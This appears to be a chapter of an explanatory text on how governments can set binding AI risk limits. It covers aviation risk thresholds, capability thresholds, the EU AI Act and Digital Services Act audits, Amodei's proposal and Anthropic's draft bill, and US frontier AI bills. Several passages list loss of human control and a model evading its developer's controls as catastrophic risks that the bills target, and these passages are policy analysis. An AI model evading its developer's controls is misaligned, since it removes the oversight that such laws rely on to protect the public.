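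A duty of reasonable care can apply before anyone is hurt, if a regulator has the power to enforce it. American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge. A party is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If a developer could spend $1 million to remove a 10% chance of $20 million in harm, the expected harm is $2 million, and failing to take the precaution is careless. But if the developer's expert testifies that the probability was only 4%, the expected harm by that estimate is $800,000, and the developer was entitled to do nothing. In September 2026, US senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic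 Risks* (2026). This power would at least force developers to produce their estimates before an accident.

A numerical limit removes the need to argue over what is reasonable. If New York required an impact ratio of at least 0.80, a tool with a ratio of 0.70 would fail no matter how much its vendor had spent on fairness.

Approval before release is stronger because the product stays off the market until the company has satisfied the regulator. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies. But the regulator's decisions are only as good as its tests. Suppose developers submit 100 models, two of which are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On average the regulator will block 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so nearly three out of four blocked models will be safe. Blocking them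 may be justified if one dangerous release could kill thousands of people, but the companies will push hard for a laxer test.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

A risk threshold is the highest probability a regulator will accept for a harm of a given severity. The best-known example is in aviation, where American and European regulators require any failure that would crash a large airliner to be "extremely improbable". Their guidance defines this as about one in a billion per flight hour. They accept a hazardous failure, which might kill a few people, about once in 10 million flight hours, and a major failure, which mainly adds to the crew's workload, about once in 100,000.

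The figure of one in a billion came from accident records and a rough assumption. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused around a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each.

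No manufacturer could demonstrate by flying that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. To be 95% confident, it would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, a century. Engineers instead measure how often components fail and use those rates to calculate the risk of combined failures. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, which is within the limit. The rules also forbid designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic.

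Software does not fit this method, because programming errors are in every copy from the start rather than developing through wear at a measurable rate. Aviation regulators therefore expect a rigorous development process instead of a failure probability for the code. The more damage an error could do, the more rigorous the process must be, with the most checks for code that could bring down the aircraft. Even aviation, which has the most famous numerical limit, thus relies partly on procedure, although a regulator must still approve the aircraft.

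### Why AI developers test capabilities instead

An AI threshold could take the same form. A government might allow a model to add no more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills over 1,000 people, but it would be difficult to check whether a model stays within that limit.

Suppose that between 10 and 1,000 people a year try to use a model to make a biological weapon, that it gives decisive help to between 1% and 50% of them, and that between 0.01% and 1% of the people it helps then carry out an attack. The low figures multiply to one attack in 100,000 years and the high figures to five attacks a year, so a developer could defend an estimate on either side of the limit. Engineers can measure how often a pump fails, but nobody has measured how many people would attempt such an attack, and attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

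In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider risk thresholds a more principled basis for decisions than a model's test scores, because people care about harm. But they think risk estimates are too unreliable to decide releases directly. They recommend that developers set a risk threshold, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. They expect risk thresholds to be used more directly if the estimates improve, and think that regulators, not companies, should ultimately set them.

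For the weapons example, analysts might conclude that a model would exceed the limit if it can guide a science graduate through every step, but not if it only explains published textbooks. They would set the capability threshold between the two. Testers could then measure whether graduates succeed with the model's help, without estimating how many terrorists there are. The uncertainty remains in the choice of threshold, but officials can debate that choice once in public instead of arguing over every release.

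The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to define levels of risk in terms of their models' capabilities and explain how they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers choose the levels themselves, as they do under the American state laws on frontier developers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal circulated in the United States, would have government agencies set the levels. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a common scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would resemble the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards.

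Such a scale would solve the problem of developers A and B because both would have to meet the same threshold. Six months seems optimistic, since the agencies must also test the scale against real incidents. But an auditor would still learn more from a rough common threshold than from B's promise of "appropriate" measures.

### The EU AI Act's bans and requirements

The EU AI Act bans some practices outright, and no audit or assessment can make them legal. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (with narrow exceptions), and building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet. A company that breaks a ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

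For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, the act mostly requires good management. The CV-screening tool is high-risk because it evaluates individual job applicants. Its vendor must identify and reduce risks, examine the training data for bias, keep logs, write technical documentation, and design the tool so people can oversee it. Breaching these duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

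The act does not specify whether a ratio of 0.70 is too low. It requires that the vendor judge the remaining risks "acceptable" and that the tool be "appropriately" accurate. European discrimination law may still make the retailer liable, but an assessor working from the act alone has no numerical threshold to apply.

Under the act, the vendor of this tool checks its own compliance without an outside assessor, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, which signals that a product meets EU rules. Most other high-risk uses on the act's list follow the same procedure. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition. Their makers may assess themselves only if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, the kind of private certifier that visited the breast-implant maker PIP. AI inside medical devices and other regulated products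 follows the assessment rules for those products.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it, regulators must presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. This helps companies by replacing legal terms such as "appropriate" with instructions engineers can follow. It also gives much of the power to decide what the law requires to standards committees, on which industry experts are well represented. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard behind the best-known AI certificate, does not by itself create this presumption.

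A national authority can still act if the presumption is wrong. Under Article 82, it can require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the act but endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the Illinois audit, this power could require a company that followed every procedure to fix its product.

The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, largely for that reason. The main dates are now:

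| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| **2 February 2025** | The original bans |
| **2 August 2025** | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| **2 August 2026** | The Commission's power to fine those developers |
| **2 December 2027** | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, originally due in August 2026 |
| **2 August 2028** | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

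Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale accidents and misuse. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Like California's computing threshold, this number only determines which developers have extra duties. Developers do not need approval before release, but the Commission can itself evaluate a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

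### Audits with fines behind them

The AI Act's high-risk rules are too new to show whether enforceable duties improve assessments. The EU's Digital Services Act is a better test, because it combines yearly outside audits with broad duties and large fines. The audits and duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess how their services contribute to harms such as illegal content and threats to children, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those harms.

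Under Article 37, each platform hires and pays its own auditor. The auditor may not have sold the platform certain other services in the previous year, and its fee may not depend on the result. If the opinion is anything less than positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain in writing why it won't and what it will do instead. The platform must also publish the audit report, with some redactions. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the underlying duties.

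The first reports came out in late 2024. The Commission decides which platforms the rules cover and publishes their names, so it is clear whether a company without a report is exempt. This avoids New York's problem with missing audits. Several reports were critical, which is encouraging given that the platforms chose and paid the auditors.

However, the overall opinions are hard to compare because one negative conclusion on any duty makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that failed to explain one setting clearly can get the same result as one that failed on 20 duties. Readers have to go through the separate conclusions, but auditors may apply different standards in reaching them. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a platform has a searchable archive of advertisements, but must decide what "effective" means before checking whether its protections for children are effective.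 One auditor might accept evidence that the platform's safety team meets regularly, while another might want evidence that fewer children see harmful videos.

The platforms can dispute such judgements in their written replies. The Commission can reach its own conclusion whatever the auditor found, so a positive audit is no defence against a later finding of breach.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, its first fine under the act. It found that the blue checkmark misled users, that the archive of advertisements was inadequate and that X had obstructed researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared, so the audits did not prompt the case.

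The case against the shopping platform Temu also depended on the Commission's own evidence. Investigators posing as customers bought products such as baby toys and small electronics, and found that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal goods. In July 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Temu's risk assessment was inaccurate because it relied on general industry information instead of details about Temu's own marketplace. An auditor who only confirmed that the assessment existed would have missed this inaccuracy.

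These cases suggest that fines matter most when the regulator can investigate for itself. They are weak evidence on whether the audits improved the platforms' conduct, since no similar group of large platforms had the same duties without the audits. They also show that enforcement can be slow, since X was fined almost two years after the case began. A frontier developer may replace its models several times in that period.

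### Amodei's call for rules like those for aircraft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for the United States to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would be subject to the rules.

Under this proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model or reverse its release if the risks were unacceptable. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei also wants limits on the blocking power, so that officials can't use it to reward allies or punish critics.

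Anthropic previously supported weaker laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the worst risks. Transparency seemed the best way to gather evidence for later rules. He thinks the risks are now clear enough to justify those rules, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved so capable at finding security flaws.

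Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that lock in its own dominance. The suspicion is reasonable because a large company can afford tests that a small rival can't, but the computing threshold would exempt most small developers.

Critics can make a more specific complaint about Anthropic's later draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential text that Politico obtained in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft omits automated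 research, the fourth danger in Amodei's essay.

The draft bill gives numbers for how severe a harm must be but describes its probability only in words. If testers found a 5% chance that a model would help cause a massacre within three years, its developer could argue that the risk was not imminent. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represents proposals the company has openly supported since June.

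The aircraft example also shows a weakness in binding risk limits. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing rated a malfunction of the aircraft's new flight-control software as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct it. It also let the software act on the reading of a single sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures was in force throughout, but it did not apply to the malfunction because of Boeing's rating. An AI regulator that lets developers decide which capabilities count as dangerous would have the same weakness.

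### Four proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals, but they had become much stricter since the summer. The first, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was a discussion draft released in June. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish risk frameworks and hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, would have licensed the IVOs to audit compliance with the transparency rules.

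The IVO in that description sounds like an Illinois auditor, but a summary from the office of Representative Trahan, one of the sponsors, lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the draft's defined terms, which suggests that the IVO would also judge safety. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says that the government would control the standard under the sponsors' plan. If an IVO found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

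The draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. For that reason Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it harmful on balance as written, despite calling it the best federal framework proposed so far.

According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, turned the draft's core into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on 23 July. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026). Under Illinois law, Developer A could save money by paying a $1 million fine to avoid a two-week delay costing $1.9 million, but a two-week violation of the FRONTIER Act could cost it $14 million. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the same delay would cost about $190 million, and the daily penalties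 would take more than six months to reach that sum.

Trahan released a revised version in November without Obernolte's formal support. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself and makes the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

Two stronger proposals followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them with the revised FRONTIER Act:

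| Proposal | Who examines the models | What they must meet | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Great American AI Act (June draft)** | Licensed IVOs | Transparency rules and a defined level of risk reduction | A court, if an attorney general asks |
| **FRONTIER Act (revised)** | IVOs | No binding federal safety standards | The government, if a model is dangerous |
| **MONITOR Act** | IVOs | Conditions for a licence | The government, by withholding approval |
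| **SAFE AI Act (discussion draft)** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | The commerce secretary |

The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model without first defining what makes a model unsafe. Officials could respond quickly to a danger nobody had predicted, but developers would not know in advance what would get a model blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, so officials would not need to go after models already released.

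The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the bill would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. One of its three sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican, making it the only one of the three current bills with support from both parties.

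The executive branch relies on a voluntary review of models before release, under Executive Order 14409. In a letter published in August by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), senators argued that a rigorous and predictable review needs a basis in law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Those auditors will start work before Congress has decided what standards they should apply.

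### Whether rules or procedures should come first

One side wants the rules set first. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations in a September letter to Senate leaders. They asked Congress to have the government, not AI companies, set mandatory safety standards, and to require independent audits. The main argument, made in the proposal for a common hazard scale, is that without agreed standards, regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them, and courts are less certain whom to hold liable. An example of an audit without a pass mark is the case of the forensic laboratory that called a 16% false negative rate "expected".

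Others think regulators don't yet know enough to set binding risk thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out this position in June 2025, after Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill and commissioned a study. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose their safety practices, and outside evaluators, whistleblowers and accident reports would provide checks on those disclosures. California's SB 53 largely follows that plan.

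In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure laws are supposed to ease the dilemma by producing the evidence for better rules. Singer and colleagues call California's disclosure law, SB 53, a first step and want the state to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it learns of serious incidents.

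The argument that too little is known to set risk thresholds is partly right. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Anthropic said in 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that the way to find suitable standards was to build a trial testing regime and learn from it. A government that set numerical limits for every danger today would be guessing at many of them.

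Regulators can set a minimum for something as easy to measure as the CV tool's pass rates without waiting for years of disclosures. They can also require every developer to guard against the theft of a model that could help make bioweapons, even without a precise estimate of the risk.

"Trust but verify" also depends on verification, but SB 53 requires no outside audit, so the state may receive evidence mainly from the companies with the most to lose from it. The approach also doesn't specify how much evidence would justify a limit. Amodei changed his position because of what a new model could do, and doesn't attribute the change to anything discovered through a disclosure law. A legislature could address this by writing the next step into the first law, for example by requiring an agency to set a common capability threshold within six months if two developers report models that come close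 to their own thresholds.

### Rules that age and rules that go unenforced

Europe's experience supports the warning about acting too early. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU scrambled to change its AI Act to cover generative models, which became popular while the law was being negotiated. The EU then adopted its high-risk rules before companies and assessors had the detailed standards they needed to apply them, so the rules had to wait.

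The bans did not have to wait, though, because a ban on social scoring applies whatever technology the government uses. Rules that forbid a result seem to stay relevant longer than rules that set a computing threshold or describe how to build a system.

Congress could also give rules an expiry date. The Cato Institute notes that most major provisions of the Great American AI Act draft would have expired unless lawmakers renewed them. An expiry date forces a review, but a divided Congress might let a useful safety rule lapse. A safer arrangement would keep the duty in force and require an agency to revise the thresholds each year, as the proposed audit standards board would do for tests.

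Putting procedures first does not keep rules from becoming outdated. Once companies have hired staff and auditors to comply with a weak disclosure rule, they have reason to defend it. Bommasani and colleagues themselves warn that early policy choices can shape a system for a long time.

Binding limits need some procedure to go with them, because a limit does little good if the regulator can't get honest measurements. Gujarat had firm limits on pollution while its auditors were falsely reporting that plants met them, and PIP sold illegal implants for years under a regime that required certification.

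According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a requirement for CAISI to clear each model before release would bind only as far as the office had the staff and tools to keep up. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. The workload looks manageable. If each developer released six models a year and a team needed four weeks per model, three teams could test all 30. The *Washington Examiner* article prefers licensed private verifiers because the right tests don't exist yet, but government evaluators could use tests that private researchers develop. With thousands of employers to cover, as in New York, a city would need private auditors or random checks.

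The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because one law can give the government power to stop dangerous releases and make developers produce evidence, while leaving the numerical limits for later. The SAFE AI Act would work roughly this way. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most other measures would take 18 months to take effect. Until then, the secretary would have to decide whether a model was too dangerous without the standards the bill calls for. A developer that thought the decision was political would have good grounds to ask a court what standard the secretary had used.
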